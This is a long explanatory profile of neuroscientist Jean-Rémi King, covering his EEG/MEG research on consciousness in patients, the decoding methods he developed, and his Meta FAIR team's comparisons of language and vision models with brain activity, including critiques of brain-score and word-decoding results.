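# Jean-Rémi King: a career from consciousness research to Meta's Brain and AI team

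## Who is Jean-Rémi King, and how did he reach Meta and the CNRS?

Jean-Rémi King is a French neuroscientist who studies how the brain handles language and how far artificial intelligence works in a similar way. He leads the Brain and AI team at Meta's Fundamental AI Research laboratory (FAIR) in Paris. He holds a research post with the CNRS, France's national research organisation, at the École Normale Supérieure (ENS), also in Paris. King writes on his homepage that he and his colleagues want to find out which brain mechanisms and which kinds of computation make people intelligent, and that they concentrate on language. The team builds deep learning algorithms, many-layered neural networks that learn from examples, and applies them to recordings of brain activity.

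### Recording and decoding brain activity

Most of this work relies on three ways of recording a brain without surgery. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The signal from a single nerve cell is far too faint to detect there, so the electrodes pick up the combined activity of a great many cells working in step. EEG can time this activity to the millisecond but locates it poorly, because the skull and scalp smear the signal. It is also cheap and portable enough to use at a hospital bedside.

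Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields produced by the same electrical activity, using sensors around the head. These fields are hundreds of millions of times weaker than the Earth's, so the machine is usually kept in a shielded room. But the skull hardly distorts them, and MEG gives a cleaner signal than EEG with the same millisecond timing.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen as fresh blood flows to active brain tissue. It can locate these changes to within a few millimetres, but the blood takes several seconds to respond. Researchers who want to know both where and when brain activity happens therefore combine methods. *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues, 2026), on which King is the last author, used fMRI for location and MEG for timing.

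Decoding means using an algorithm to infer from brain activity what a person sees, hears or does. Researchers record a brain during known events, such as pictures appearing on a screen, and train the algorithm to link recordings to events. They then test it on new recordings. If it does better than chance, the recordings contain information about the events. One example from King's team is Brain2Qwerty, which Lévy, Zhang and colleagues tested on 35 healthy volunteers in *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025). The volunteers briefly memorised sentences and then typed them, and the algorithm had to reconstruct the text from their brain activity. Its character error rate averaged 32% with MEG and 67% with EEG. Its errors suggest that it depends on the brain's control of movement, with some contribution from higher-level thinking, so "mind-reading" describes it poorly.

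In encoding, the algorithm does the reverse and predicts brain activity from the picture or sentence. In *The Digital Brain Project* (2026), the Rothschild Hospital Foundation compares a successful encoding model to a digital twin of the brain.

### From AI to neuroscience

King started out in AI. In Wilson's *Deep learning algorithms, natural language processing, and the brain, with Jean-Rémi King*, a 2023 podcast interview, he traces his interest in the field to Lego Mindstorms, a robot kit that children could program. He did his first internship in an AI laboratory in about 2000. According to his CV, he took a bachelor's degree in psychology and artificial intelligence at the University of Hertfordshire in England from 2005 to 2008.

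In about 2007, when AI was producing little that worked, King's professors advised him to try another subject, "maybe something with a real future". He chose neuroscience because it looked like the more mature field, he recalled in The Decoder's *Meta Neuroscientist King* in March 2025. Between 2008 and 2010 he did a double master's in brain and mind sciences at University College London and two Paris institutions, the ENS and Université Pierre et Marie Curie.

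He stayed at Pierre et Marie Curie for his doctorate, from 2010 to 2014. His supervisors were Stanislas Dehaene, of the NeuroSpin brain-imaging centre near Paris, and Lionel Naccache, of the Paris Brain Institute. The Direction Générale de l'Armement, the French defence procurement agency, gave him a scholarship for 2010 to 2013. He studied consciousness by applying decoding to healthy volunteers and to patients with disorders of consciousness, some of whom cannot show a doctor whether they are aware. At the time, he used machine learning to analyse complicated data, and he told The Decoder that it felt like "statistics on steroids". In 2015 he won the thesis prize of the Chancellerie des Universités de Paris.

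That year he also began a postdoc at New York University on a Marie Skłodowska-Curie Global Fellowship, a European Union grant for researchers working outside Europe. He worked there until 2018 with David Poeppel, a specialist in speech and language, and Lucia Melloni, who studies perception and consciousness. Wolf Singer, of the Frankfurt Institute for Advanced Studies, collaborated on the project. In 2017, a year before King joined an AI laboratory, the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness awarded him its William James Prize.

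King places his return to AI much earlier. He told The Decoder that he came back to the border between the two fields in 2011 or 2012, which would put it in the middle of his doctorate. Deep learning was taking off, and he wanted to find principles of reasoning that might hold for both brains and algorithms. Yet his publications up to 2018 mostly concern consciousness, working memory and methods for analysing brain recordings, and his comparisons of language algorithms with the brain begin in about 2020. His interest may well go back to 2012, but the research he is now best known for took shape at FAIR.

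### Why Meta wanted a neuroscientist

Meta, then called Facebook, approached King in 2018. He told Wilson he was surprised and wondered what use he could be to the company. FAIR's researchers were publishing their papers and releasing their code and models, which persuaded him because he thought it was a healthy way to do good research and contribute to the common good.

Nobody at Meta told King directly why it had hired him, but he offered The Decoder a guess. Most of FAIR's early researchers worked on computer vision or language processing, and he thinks its leaders decided at some point that they did not want everyone thinking the same way, so they hired a few physicists and him. He also says that Yann LeCun, the AI pioneer who launched the laboratory, and Joelle Pineau, who later ran it, wanted to continue a long-standing exchange between neuroscience and AI. Artificial neural networks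 took their name from neuroscience and also, King says, the idea of arranging their units in a hierarchy of layers. He was recalling other people's motives seven years later, but his account fits what happened next, since FAIR left him free to continue the research he was already doing.

FAIR gave researchers that freedom as a matter of policy. King told Wilson that managers cannot know which fundamental research will succeed, and find it hard even to tell whether a researcher is doing good work. FAIR therefore followed the practice of universities, hiring good people, letting them choose their subjects and relying on anonymous peer review to judge the results. King thought LeCun had brought this philosophy from Bell Labs, the American telephone company's research laboratory, where LeCun once worked and where scientists had similar freedom.

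Some of FAIR's research had an obvious commercial use. Image recognition, for example, can help filter pornography from Facebook. King placed himself at the opposite end, among researchers trying to understand what allows a system to learn much more efficiently. He mostly exchanged ideas with other teams, and only sometimes code. In 2023, he was talking with the group behind DINOv2, a vision model that learns from images without human labels, about whether neuroscience could help improve or evaluate such models. The exchange seems to have continued, because Raugel and colleagues built their 2026 study around DINOv2's successor, DINOv3.

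All this is an employee's description of his employer, but his publication record supports the part about openness. In his first five years at Meta, he published in journals such as *Nature Human Behaviour* and *Communications Biology*, and at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences.

### The CNRS post and the habilitation

King's CNRS post dates from 2019, a year after he joined Meta. The post is at the Laboratoire des Systèmes Perceptifs, a perception laboratory at the ENS, and he works at Meta on detachment from it. Detachment (*détachement*) is a French arrangement that lets public employees work for another employer while keeping their public post. They continue to earn promotion and pension rights in the public service and can return to it when the detachment ends. English has no settled word for this. The World Science Festival's short biography, *Jean-Rémi King*, describes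 him as "detailed" to Meta.

The team's work is closely tied to French public research, as King's choice of co-supervisors shows. He and Alexandre Gramfort supervised the doctorate of Charlotte Caucheteux, first author of many of the team's early language papers, in a partnership between FAIR and Inria, the national institute for computer science. He supervised Théo Desbordes with Dehaene, King's own former supervisor, and Linnea Evanson with Pierre Bourdillon, a neurosurgeon at the Rothschild Hospital Foundation in Paris.

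All five doctoral students in King's CV had at least one other supervisor. The habilitation, the French qualification to direct research, would allow him to direct a thesis in his own right. The École Normale Supérieure scheduled his defence for 27 May 2026, under the title *In Search of the Neural Code of Human Languages*, according to its public notice, *Avis de soutenance HDR* (2026). His doctorate was on consciousness, but this title presents language as the subject of his mature work. The jury was to have seven members, among them Emmanuel Dupoux of the ENS and Ghislaine Dehaene-Lambertz of the CNRS, whose experiments on repeated sentences King had cited to Wilson. Such notices come out before the defence, so this one doesn't show whether it went ahead or whether King passed.

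### FAIR since 2025

King credits LeCun and Pineau with his hiring, and both have since left Meta. LeCun stepped down as FAIR's director in 2018, the year King arrived, but stayed on as chief AI scientist. Pineau took over the research division in 2023 and became the face of Meta's policy of releasing its models for others to use and modify. On 1 April 2025 she announced that she would leave at the end of May, according to Fortune's *Meta AI research division boss, face of company's 'open-source' approach* (2025). She then joined Cohere, another AI company, according to RTTNews's *Meta's Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun To Depart And Launch AI Start-up*; Meta also laid off 600 people from its AI division that year.

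Meta then made LeCun report to Alexandr Wang, the 28-year-old founder of the data company Scale AI, whom it had recruited to run a new Superintelligence Lab. FAIR was to remain the main research hub, according to The Decoder's *LeCun now reports to Alexandr Wang*. On 19 November 2025, LeCun told employees in a memo that he would leave at the end of the year to start a company, as Bloomberg reported in *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025).

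Meta's tighter controls on research publications may matter more to King than either departure, because open publication had persuaded him to join the company. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*, Meta imposed the controls while it was moving towards more closed, product-driven work, and FAIR's researchers regarded them as a limit on their academic freedom.

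It is less clear who runs FAIR now. The website labindex, a weak source for this, lists Rob Fergus, one of the laboratory's founders, as director since May 2025. In June 2026 Dawn Song, a computer security researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, became Meta's vice president for AI research (Chow, 2026, *Meta's new AI research chief says agents are next big real-world milestone*). Pineau had held the same title. But Song joined the Superintelligence Lab and reports to its head, Nat Friedman, according to Wallstreetcn's *计算机安全第一人宋晓冬，加入Meta*, so her appointment doesn't necessarily mean that FAIR has a new director.

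King's team kept publishing through these changes. In spring 2026 it released TRIBE v2, a model by Banville, King and colleagues that predicts how a human brain will respond to video, sound and text. heise online's *Meta FAIR* credits the model to FAIR's Paris team, and King spoke about it as a Meta researcher in IBM's *The brain in the machine*. The latest dated evidence of his position at Meta is from May 2026, when Raugel and colleagues listed him with a Meta affiliation and email address. The latest dated evidence of his CNRS post and his leadership of the team is from March 2025, when The Decoder interviewed him and described him as a CNRS researcher who led the Brain and AI team at Meta.

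Later evidence is more about Meta's brain research than King's job. On 29 June 2026, Meta AI published *From Brain Waves to Words*, a post about Brain2Qwerty. A month later, the Rothschild Hospital Foundation announced another $10 million for the Digital Brain Project, which Meta funds, bringing the total to $15 million. Nine academic teams will each receive up to $500,000 to record people's brain activity while they play games, solve problems and make decisions, and the project is to release the anonymised data and the resulting models publicly. Two of King's earlier collaborators help to steer the project, Melloni on its scientific committee and Bourdillon on its executive committee. In November, The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) listed Meta first among the groups that had released or begun building large AI models of the brain that year.

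## What did he find about consciousness in Paris and New York?

On 31 January 2014, King defended his thesis, *Signatures electro-magnétiques de la conscience dans le cerveau normal et pathologique* (King, 2014). In it, he treated two questions together: how the brain makes some of the information it handles conscious, and how to tell whether a patient who is awake but cannot communicate is conscious. He hoped that if conscious processing left a recognisable trace in brain activity, doctors could look for the same trace at the bedside.

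Doctors normally judge consciousness by behaviour. They diagnose a vegetative state in patients who are awake at times but show no deliberate response, and a minimally conscious state in those who sometimes respond deliberately. This approach misses patients who are conscious but cannot show it. When King was writing, brain-scanning studies suggested that these might make up 15 to 20% of patients with a vegetative diagnosis.

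### Global workspace theory

King's supervisors, Dehaene and Naccache, took their idea of what to look for from global workspace theory, which they had spent about 15 years developing with the neurobiologist Jean-Pierre Changeux, according to the Paris Brain Institute. They built on earlier work by the psychologist Bernard Baars. In this theory, many specialised parts of the brain process information at once, and we are unaware of most of what they do. A piece of information becomes conscious when a network of distant areas, especially in the frontal and parietal lobes, takes it up, keeps it active and broadcasts it to the rest of the brain.

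A very faint or brief image would still activate the visual areas, but too weakly to set off the broadcast. *Distinct cortical codes and temporal dynamics for conscious and unconscious percepts* describes the theory as predicting that this unconscious information should then decay within a few hundred milliseconds. So a conscious brain should share more information over long distances, and consciously perceived information should last longer. King helped develop a method for testing each prediction.

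Other theories make similar predictions. Victor Lamme, who sat on King's thesis jury, holds that consciousness depends on feedback loops between brain areas, and that loops towards the back of the brain may be enough. Evidence of more communication in conscious brains would be consistent with both theories.

### Measuring shared information

EEG makes it hard to tell whether two brain areas are communicating. Each electrode picks up signals from a mixture of areas, and the signal from a single area can reach several electrodes. A blink or a tense muscle also shows up at nearly every electrode. Two electrodes can therefore record similar signals even when the areas beneath them aren't communicating.

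King and his colleague Jacobo Sitt designed weighted symbolic mutual information (wSMI) to get round this. The calculation takes three voltage readings from one electrode, for example 32 milliseconds apart, and records only how they rank from lowest to highest. There are six possible rankings, including a steady rise and a steady fall, so the recording becomes a string made up of six different symbols. The calculation does the same for a second electrode and counts how often each of the 36 possible pairs of symbols occurs at the same moment.

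It then discards 12 of the 36 pairs. Six are pairs of identical symbols, which a single source could produce by reaching both electrodes. The other six are mirror images, such as a rise at one electrode and a fall at the other, which could come from the two sides of one electrical source. Imperatori, Betta and colleagues (2019), in *EEG functional connectivity metrics wPLI and wSMI account for distinct types*, give the formula, which in simpler notation is:

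$$
\mathrm{wSMI}=\frac{1}{\log 6}\sum_{i=1}^{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6} w_{ij}\,r_{ij}\,\log\frac{r_{ij}}{p_i\,q_j}
$$

Here $i$ is one of the six symbols at the first electrode, and $j$ is one of the six at the second. The terms $p_i$ and $q_j$ are how often each symbol occurs at its electrode, and $r_{ij}$ is how often the two coincide. The weight $w_{ij}$ is 0 for the 12 discarded pairs and 1 for the rest. If two symbols coincide as often as they would by chance, the fraction equals 1, its logarithm is 0 and the pair adds nothing.

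Suppose each symbol makes up 1/6 of the recording at both electrodes. A steady rise at one electrode should then coincide by chance with a rise and drop at the other 1/36 of the time. If they coincide 1/12 of the time, that pair adds $\frac{1}{12}\times\frac{\log 3}{\log 6}$, or about 0.05, to the total.

The weighting also discards any real communication that happens to produce the same symbol at both electrodes. wSMI falls towards zero for electrodes less than 5 centimetres apart, so it is of little use for studying exchanges between neighbouring areas.

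### What the measure showed in patients

In 2013, King, Sitt and their colleagues published their results from 181 EEG recordings of 126 people: 75 recordings of patients in a vegetative state, 68 of minimally conscious patients, 24 of conscious patients with brain damage and 14 of healthy volunteers. Each recording used 256 electrodes, which gave 32,640 pairs of sites, and the team took the median wSMI across those pairs.

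The median wSMI rose with the level of consciousness. King reports how well it separated the groups as an area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Comparing vegetative patients with minimally conscious patients gave an AUC of 0.73, with conscious patients 0.80, and with healthy volunteers 0.85. An AUC of 0.73 means that a randomly chosen recording from a minimally conscious patient would have a higher wSMI than one from a vegetative patient about 73% of the time. The groups differed clearly, but individual values overlapped too much for wSMI to diagnose a patient by itself.

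The difference between vegetative and minimally conscious patients was present whether the cause was a lack of oxygen, a head injury or a stroke. It appeared over medium and long distances, as global workspace theory predicts. But it was largest towards the back of the head, whereas the theory emphasises the frontal lobes. King acknowledged this apparent conflict and pointed out that areas at the back are also important hubs in the brain's networks. He also accepted that the results were compatible with Lamme's theory. They therefore support the general idea that consciousness depends on communication between brain areas more than they support global workspace theory in particular.

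King and Sitt's first submission used the measure without weighting and already found a significant difference between vegetative and minimally conscious patients. They thought of the weights while revising the paper, and the weighted version did much better. Choosing an analysis after seeing the data can make a result look stronger than it is, so tests by other teams on other people are valuable. Imperatori and colleagues tested 12 healthy adults and found that their wSMI was lower in deep sleep than when they were awake. Deep sleep is very different from brain injury, but people seldom have conscious experiences in it, and the change was in the direction King would have predicted.

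The team also tried combining wSMI with other measures. In *Large scale screening of neural signatures of consciousness in patients*, Sitt, King and El Karoui (2014) found that the most reliable signs of consciousness were the strength of slow brain rhythms, the complexity of the EEG and the exchange of information between electrodes. Together, these measures allowed a computer to classify patients automatically. Like the wSMI study, this one treated the bedside diagnosis as correct, so a measure that detected consciousness in a patient misdiagnosed as vegetative would have counted as wrong.

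### The dispute over sound sequences

During the recordings, the patients listened to a test that Tristan Bekinschtein and colleagues, including Dehaene and Naccache, had published in 2009. It plays tones in groups of five, either all the same or with a different last tone. The odd tone is a local surprise, and the brain reacts to it even when the listener is inattentive or unconscious.

The test also includes a global surprise. If most groups in a block end with an odd tone, listeners come to expect it, and five identical tones become the unusual event. To detect this, the brain has to track a pattern over several seconds, which many researchers believe requires consciousness.

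In another 2013 study, King's team tried to decode both reactions in patients. The review *Computational predictive processing models of consciousness* reports that they could decode the local surprise in every group. For the global surprise, the AUC was 0.502 in vegetative patients (no better than chance), 0.517 in minimally conscious patients and 0.562 in conscious patients. This order fits the idea that the global reaction needs consciousness. But 0.517 is so close to chance that a doctor could conclude very little from failing to detect the reaction in a particular patient.

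Another team (Tzovara, Simonin and colleagues, 2015) then reported the global reaction in coma patients. They tested 24 patients whose brains had been short of oxygen and who were under sedation and cooling treatment, and decoded the reaction above chance in 10. If they were right, the global reaction could not be a sign of consciousness.

Naccache, King and nine others disputed this conclusion in a 2015 letter, *Neural detection of complex sound sequences or of statistical regularities*. As its title indicates, they raised the possibility that the patients' brains were detecting simpler statistical regularities in the sounds. Tzovara and colleagues published a *Reply* with further details of their results, which they still described as unconscious processing of global patterns.

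The exchange didn't settle the matter. In December 2024, the plan for a new study, *Complex auditory regularity processing across levels of consciousness in coma*, still described using the global reaction to detect hidden consciousness as controversial. The study is meant to test 30 comatose patients on the first day of coma. Until there is a clear answer, doctors should be cautious about treating the reaction as proof that someone is conscious.

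### Temporal generalization

To test whether conscious information lasts longer, King needed to follow a pattern of brain activity over time. Ordinary decoding can't do this, because researchers train a separate decoder for each moment. If every decoder succeeds, the information was present throughout, but the result doesn't show whether one brain area held it the whole time or a series of areas passed it along.

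Temporal generalization can distinguish the two. Researchers train a decoder at one moment and test it at all the others. If it still works later, the same pattern of activity is still there or has come back. Other scientists had used the idea occasionally before King and Dehaene turned it into a systematic method.

Suppose that a decoder has to tell expected sounds from unexpected ones, and that guessing would give 50% correct. If the information passes along a chain of brief stages, the results might look like these invented figures:

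| Trained at | Tested at 100 ms | Tested at 200 ms | Tested at 300 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| 200 ms | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| 300 ms | 50% | 50% | 70% |

Each decoder works only at the moment it was trained for, and the successes form a diagonal. If one state lasts the whole time, they fill a square:

| Trained at | Tested at 100 ms | Tested at 200 ms | Tested at 300 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
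| 100 ms | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 200 ms | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 300 ms | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Ordinary decoding gives only the diagonal, which is 70% three times in both tables.

King, Gramfort and colleagues (2014) found both shapes in one experiment, reported in *Two Distinct Dynamic Modes Subtend the Detection of Unexpected Sounds*. They recorded nine healthy volunteers with MEG during the five-tone test. The local surprise could be decoded for about 400 milliseconds, but each decoder worked for only about 100 milliseconds on average, which gave a diagonal. The global surprise gave a nearly perfect square that lasted until the recording stopped at 700 milliseconds.

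The team had predicted this difference. They expected a local surprise to send an error signal through a series of areas, and a global surprise to keep one network active while the brain updated its memory of the pattern.

The local result did not fit a simple chain. A decoder trained at 114 milliseconds had an AUC of 0.34 at 200 milliseconds, well below chance. The pattern of activity had partly flipped, so the decoder misclassified ordinary sounds as unexpected and the reverse. King and colleagues therefore claimed a clear chain only between 150 and 450 milliseconds. They also released the code in MNE, a free software package for analysing brain recordings, so that other laboratories could use the method.

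### How the brain holds on to unseen images

King was in New York when he published his most direct test of the theory with Dehaene, who was in Paris. In *Brain Mechanisms Underlying the Brief Maintenance of Seen and Unseen Sensory Information* (King, Pescetelli and Dehaene, 2016), 20 young adults looked at a grating, a small patch of stripes, while an MEG machine recorded their brain activity. The grating appeared for 17 milliseconds, and a second pattern soon followed to mask it. A new grating, tilted 30 degrees to one side or the other, came 800 milliseconds after the first. The volunteers had to say which way it had turned, then rate how well they had seen the first grating, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (clearly).

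Overall, participants gave the right direction 85% of the time. Even when they rated the first grating as completely unseen, they were right 58% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so they must have kept some trace of its angle.

The recordings also contained a trace of gratings that people reported not seeing. For about the first 250 milliseconds, the team could decode the grating's angle and contrast, among other features, and the signals were much the same whether or not people reported seeing it. After that, the team could decode only its presence, angle and visibility. During the delay, the AUC for telling whether a grating had appeared was 0.75 when people had seen it clearly and 0.64 when they reported seeing nothing.

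Global workspace theory could have accommodated this if the unseen image had stayed in the early visual stages without reaching the rest of the brain. Temporal generalization tested this, because decoders trained on the early activity should then have worked well throughout the delay. But they barely worked on unseen gratings, with an AUC of 0.53, so the information had moved beyond those early stages.

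King and colleagues also tested the idea that the brain reactivates the early stages only for images that people see, but found no difference between seen and unseen gratings. None of the six simple models they tested explained all the results.

The results fitted a combination of several models. Both seen and unseen images passed through all the stages, and the later stages maintained them. The late response to unseen images was weaker and faded sooner. Decoders trained to detect a grating during the delay worked for about 290 milliseconds when it was unseen and 440 to 480 milliseconds when it was seen.

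King and his colleagues called for a partial revision of theories of awareness, because information had reached the late stages of processing and lasted there without people reporting that they saw anything. This is a problem for any theory in which reaching those stages is enough for consciousness. But the late activity rose with visibility, as global workspace theory predicts. They suggested that the brain may use the strength of the evidence to judge whether it has seen something, and that the trace of an unseen image is too weak to distinguish from noise.

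I find the evidence for the presence of an unseen grating much stronger than the evidence for its angle.

The main analysis failed to detect the angle during the delay, and only an additional analysis found a faint trace of it. MEG also locates activity poorly, so the study gives stronger evidence of when the information moved on than of where it went. Participants may also sometimes have given a rating of 0 to a very faint experience, as the authors acknowledged.

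They also wondered whether a longer delay would give the same result. King co-authored a study that tested one, *A Theory of Working Memory Without Consciousness or Sustained Activity* (2017), led by Darinka Trübutschek in Dehaene's group. People could report the location of an unseen target better than chance after several seconds, although the sustained brain activity that accompanied seen targets had vanished. The team proposed that temporary changes in the connections between nerve cells had stored the location while the cells were quiet. If so, sustained activity may help hold an unseen image for less than a second, but memory can outlast that activity.

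### The turn to language

The project that took King to New York already included language. It was about "Bayesian computations" in the brain, including those behind perception and grammar. Bayesian computations combine what you already expect with new evidence. King had used the same idea in his thesis, in a mathematical model of how people decide whether they have seen something.

FIAS, the Frankfurt institute that hosted the grant, says on its project page, *Bayesian computations in the human neocortex*, that King wanted to know how the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, carries out Bayesian calculations. Expectations and incoming evidence might occupy different layers of the neocortex or travel in brain rhythms of different speeds. He then planned to test whether the same calculations are the building blocks of syntax, the way we combine words into sentences. He would use MEG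 and recordings from electrodes implanted in patients for medical reasons.

The European Union's project database, CORDIS, describes the same project in almost the same words. The 2016 grating study also acknowledges this grant, number 660086, so the grant supported work on consciousness as well as his move towards studying language.

In New York, King also began working on speech with Laura Gwilliams, then a doctoral student at New York University. They published one of the main results with Poeppel and the linguist Alec Marantz in *Neural dynamics of phoneme sequences reveal position-invariant code for content and order* (2022). They used MEG to record 21 people listening to two hours of short stories, and used decoding to track how the brain processed each speech sound. Speech sounds arrive so quickly that the brain is still processing one when the next begins, and the team found that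 the brain keeps the three most recent sounds active at once. The pattern for each sound changes over time, which lets the brain keep track of the order of the sounds.

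## What has his team at Meta shown about language and the brain?

After studying speech sounds in New York, King began work at Meta comparing the brain with machines that process language. His team also builds systems that turn brain recordings into text. His doctoral students and colleagues lead the work, and King is usually the last author on the team's papers, the place for the senior researcher.

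### How to compare a language model with a brain

The researchers give a person and a language model the same sentences. They record the person's brain activity with a scanner and save the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each word in its context. They then look for a linear map from the activations to the recordings. For each point in the brain, the map predicts the measured signal by multiplying each activation by a weight and adding up the results.

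If $X$ holds the activations and $Y$ the brain recordings, a common way to find the weights $W$ is ridge regression:

$$
\hat{W}=\arg\min_{W}\;\lVert Y-XW\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2
$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second penalises large weights, which keeps the map from fitting noise. The researchers then apply the map to sentences they left out of the fitting and calculate the brain score, the correlation between predicted and measured activity:

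$$
\text{brain score}=\mathrm{corr}\left(Y_{\text{test}},\,X_{\text{test}}\hat{W}\right)
$$

A brain score is a correlation, so a score of 0.1 means the prediction accounts for about 1% (0.1 squared) of the variation in the signal. Even a perfect model would score below 1 because brain recordings are noisy.

The map is deliberately simple because a more powerful one could compute information that the language model does not represent, and the score would then reflect the map as much as the model.

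### What makes a model resemble the brain?

Charlotte Caucheteux and King used this method in *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* (2022). They analysed fMRI and MEG recordings of 102 people reading 400 separate sentences. They trained dozens of language models of different designs and sizes and took snapshots of each during training, so that they could separate the effects of design, training and performance. Brain scores depended most on how well a model could predict a word from its context. The models' middle layers matched the brain best.

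These models learned by predicting a missing or upcoming word. In *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain listening to speech* (2023), Caucheteux, Alexandre Gramfort and King tested whether the brain predicts further ahead. They compared fMRI recordings of 304 people listening to short stories with activations from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Adding the activations for a group of later words to those for the current word raised the brain score. The gain was largest for words about eight ahead, or roughly three seconds of speech. Frontal and parietal areas matched more distant and more abstract predictions than temporal areas did.

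King summarized these findings for The Decoder in March 2025, saying that a model's performance on its task predicts its similarity to the brain better than its size does. Later work from his team complicated this for vision. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025), Joséphine Raugel and colleagues trained versions of the vision model DINOv3 that differed in size, amount of training and type of image. All three affected how closely a model resembled the brain. The best match came from the largest models, trained longest on the kind of pictures people take in everyday life.

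More surprisingly, the resemblance appeared in a particular order. Early in training, DINOv3 matched the brain's first responses to an image, in the visual areas. It needed far more training to match later responses, including those in the prefrontal cortex. The areas it matched last are also among those that grow most as a child's brain develops.

Linnea Evanson and colleagues looked for a similar progression in children in *Emergence of Language in the Developing Brain* (2025). Surgeons had implanted electrodes in 46 children, teenagers and adults to locate the source of their epilepsy, and more than 7,400 electrodes recorded the patients' brain activity while they listened to *The Little Prince*. Even children aged two to five had clear responses to speech sounds, but responses to whole words appeared in the brain's association areas only in older patients. Language models followed a comparable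 path as they were trained, and some of what they learned matched only the adult brain. All the patients had epilepsy, and the study compared people of different ages instead of following the same children as they grew up.

### Does a good match mean the same computation?

Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth think the results about prediction have a simpler explanation. In *Predictive coding or just feature discovery?*, they accept that language models predict brain activity well, but deny that this is evidence that the brain constantly predicts the next word. A model trained to predict words has to learn grammar, meaning and topic. Any system that learns such a wide range of features could predict brain activity well, whatever its training task.

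As evidence, they report that the ability to predict future words was not the best explanation of why some representations matched the brain better than others. They also report that, within a single language model, the layers best at predicting the next word were worse models of the brain than other layers.

The second finding agrees with Caucheteux and King's earlier finding about middle layers, but it is harder to reconcile with the view that the 2023 study proved the brain forecasts eight words ahead. Later words in a story also contain information about its current topic, so adding them could improve the description of what a listener has already understood.

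Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues question the brain score itself in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024). They reanalysed three datasets from an influential study by another group, which had shuffled its recordings before dividing them into training and test sets. Because brain activity changes slowly, a test recording was often nearly identical to training recordings made just before or after it. A trivial feature that captured only this closeness in time predicted brain activity better than the language models did, and accounted for most of what they had seemed to explain.

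When Feghhi and colleagues kept neighbouring recordings together, much of the remaining score in the dataset they studied most closely came from sentence length, the sentence's position in the passage and the meanings of individual words. Context and sentence structure added only a little. The data were not King's, so this doesn't refute his team's results, but it shows how a high score can arise without much shared processing.

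The studies of training partly address both criticisms. Sentence length and slow drift in the recordings could hardly explain why a vision model comes to match different brain areas in a particular order. But any system that builds complex features from simple ones may develop the simple ones first. The shared order is good evidence that brains and models arrive at similar representations, and weaker evidence that they learn or compute in the same way. The phrase "partially converge", from the title of the 2022 paper, is still a fair description.

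### TRIBE: predicting the whole brain

Stéphane d'Ascoli has led the team's attempt to predict brain responses to film, sound and text with one model. In *TRIBE*, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2025) combined existing AI models of all three and won the Algonauts 2025 competition for predicting brain activity. Models that used only one kind of input predicted activity well in the matching part of the brain, such as the visual areas for video, but the combined model did better in the association areas, which combine information from different senses.

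*A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) presents the second version, TRIBE v2, based on more than 1,000 hours of fMRI from 720 people. TRIBE v2 passes video, sound and text through three existing models, which stay unchanged during training. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, combines their outputs and predicts activity at about 20,000 points on the brain's surface once a second. According to *RABBiT* (2026), which introduces a rival model, TRIBE v2 allows five seconds for the blood to respond.

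TRIBE v2 is meant to let researchers run experiments "in silico", on the model instead of a person. A researcher could try hundreds of sentences or pictures on it and scan volunteers only for the promising ones. As a test, d'Ascoli and colleagues repeated classic vision and language experiments on the model and recovered a variety of known results. They also report that TRIBE v2 is several times more accurate than traditional linear encoding models.

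TRIBE v2 learns a complicated map from AI activations to the brain, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about how similar the two are than a linear map's would be. It is better understood as a tool for prediction.

TRIBE v2 also loses much of the information about where things are in a video, because it averages video features across the picture. *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026) points out that the original tests left out some of the best-established facts about the senses, including the map of the visual field in the early visual cortex. A model can reproduce many famous experiments and still lack this map, so a researcher would need to check TRIBE v2 against real brains before trusting it on a new question.

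### From heard speech to typed sentences

The team's decoding work began with people listening to speech. Défossez, Caucheteux and colleagues trained a network to match a few seconds of brain activity with the clip the person was hearing (*Decoding speech perception from non-invasive brain recordings*, 2023; preprint 2022). On one set of MEG recordings, it picked the right clip 41% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. With EEG, it was right only about 5% of the time. The network chose from a fixed list of clips, which is much easier than writing out what someone heard.

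The next step was to decode single words. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025) tested a method on 723 people who read or listened to sentences. The method used three seconds of brain activity from the start of each word. Decoding all the words of a sentence together improved accuracy by about half on average.

Oxford researchers Jayalath and Parker Jones have since found that most of this improvement may have had nothing to do with the brain (*Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, 2026). Most words last much less than three seconds, so the recordings for neighbouring words overlap. The network could use this overlap to work out how long each word lasted, and a very short word is more likely to be "the" than "elephant". When the researchers replaced the MEG signal with artificial noise that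 overlapped in the same way, the method identified 22.0% of words correctly, compared with 22.3% from real recordings. When it had to decode each word separately, it identified 9.5% from real recordings, still well above the 2% expected from guessing among 50 words.

This is a serious problem for the word-decoding result. Jarod Lévy and Mingfang Zhang worked with King on a different approach, Brain2Qwerty, which decodes sentences that people type.

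Typing has an advantage over listening because each letter comes with a finger movement, which produces a strong signal in the brain's motor areas. Thirty-five volunteers, all skilled typists, tested the first version by typing Spanish sentences of five to eight words without seeing the result. Their keyboard had silver springs because ordinary springs would have disturbed the MEG scanner. A small square on the screen turned slightly at each keystroke to keep their eyes still.

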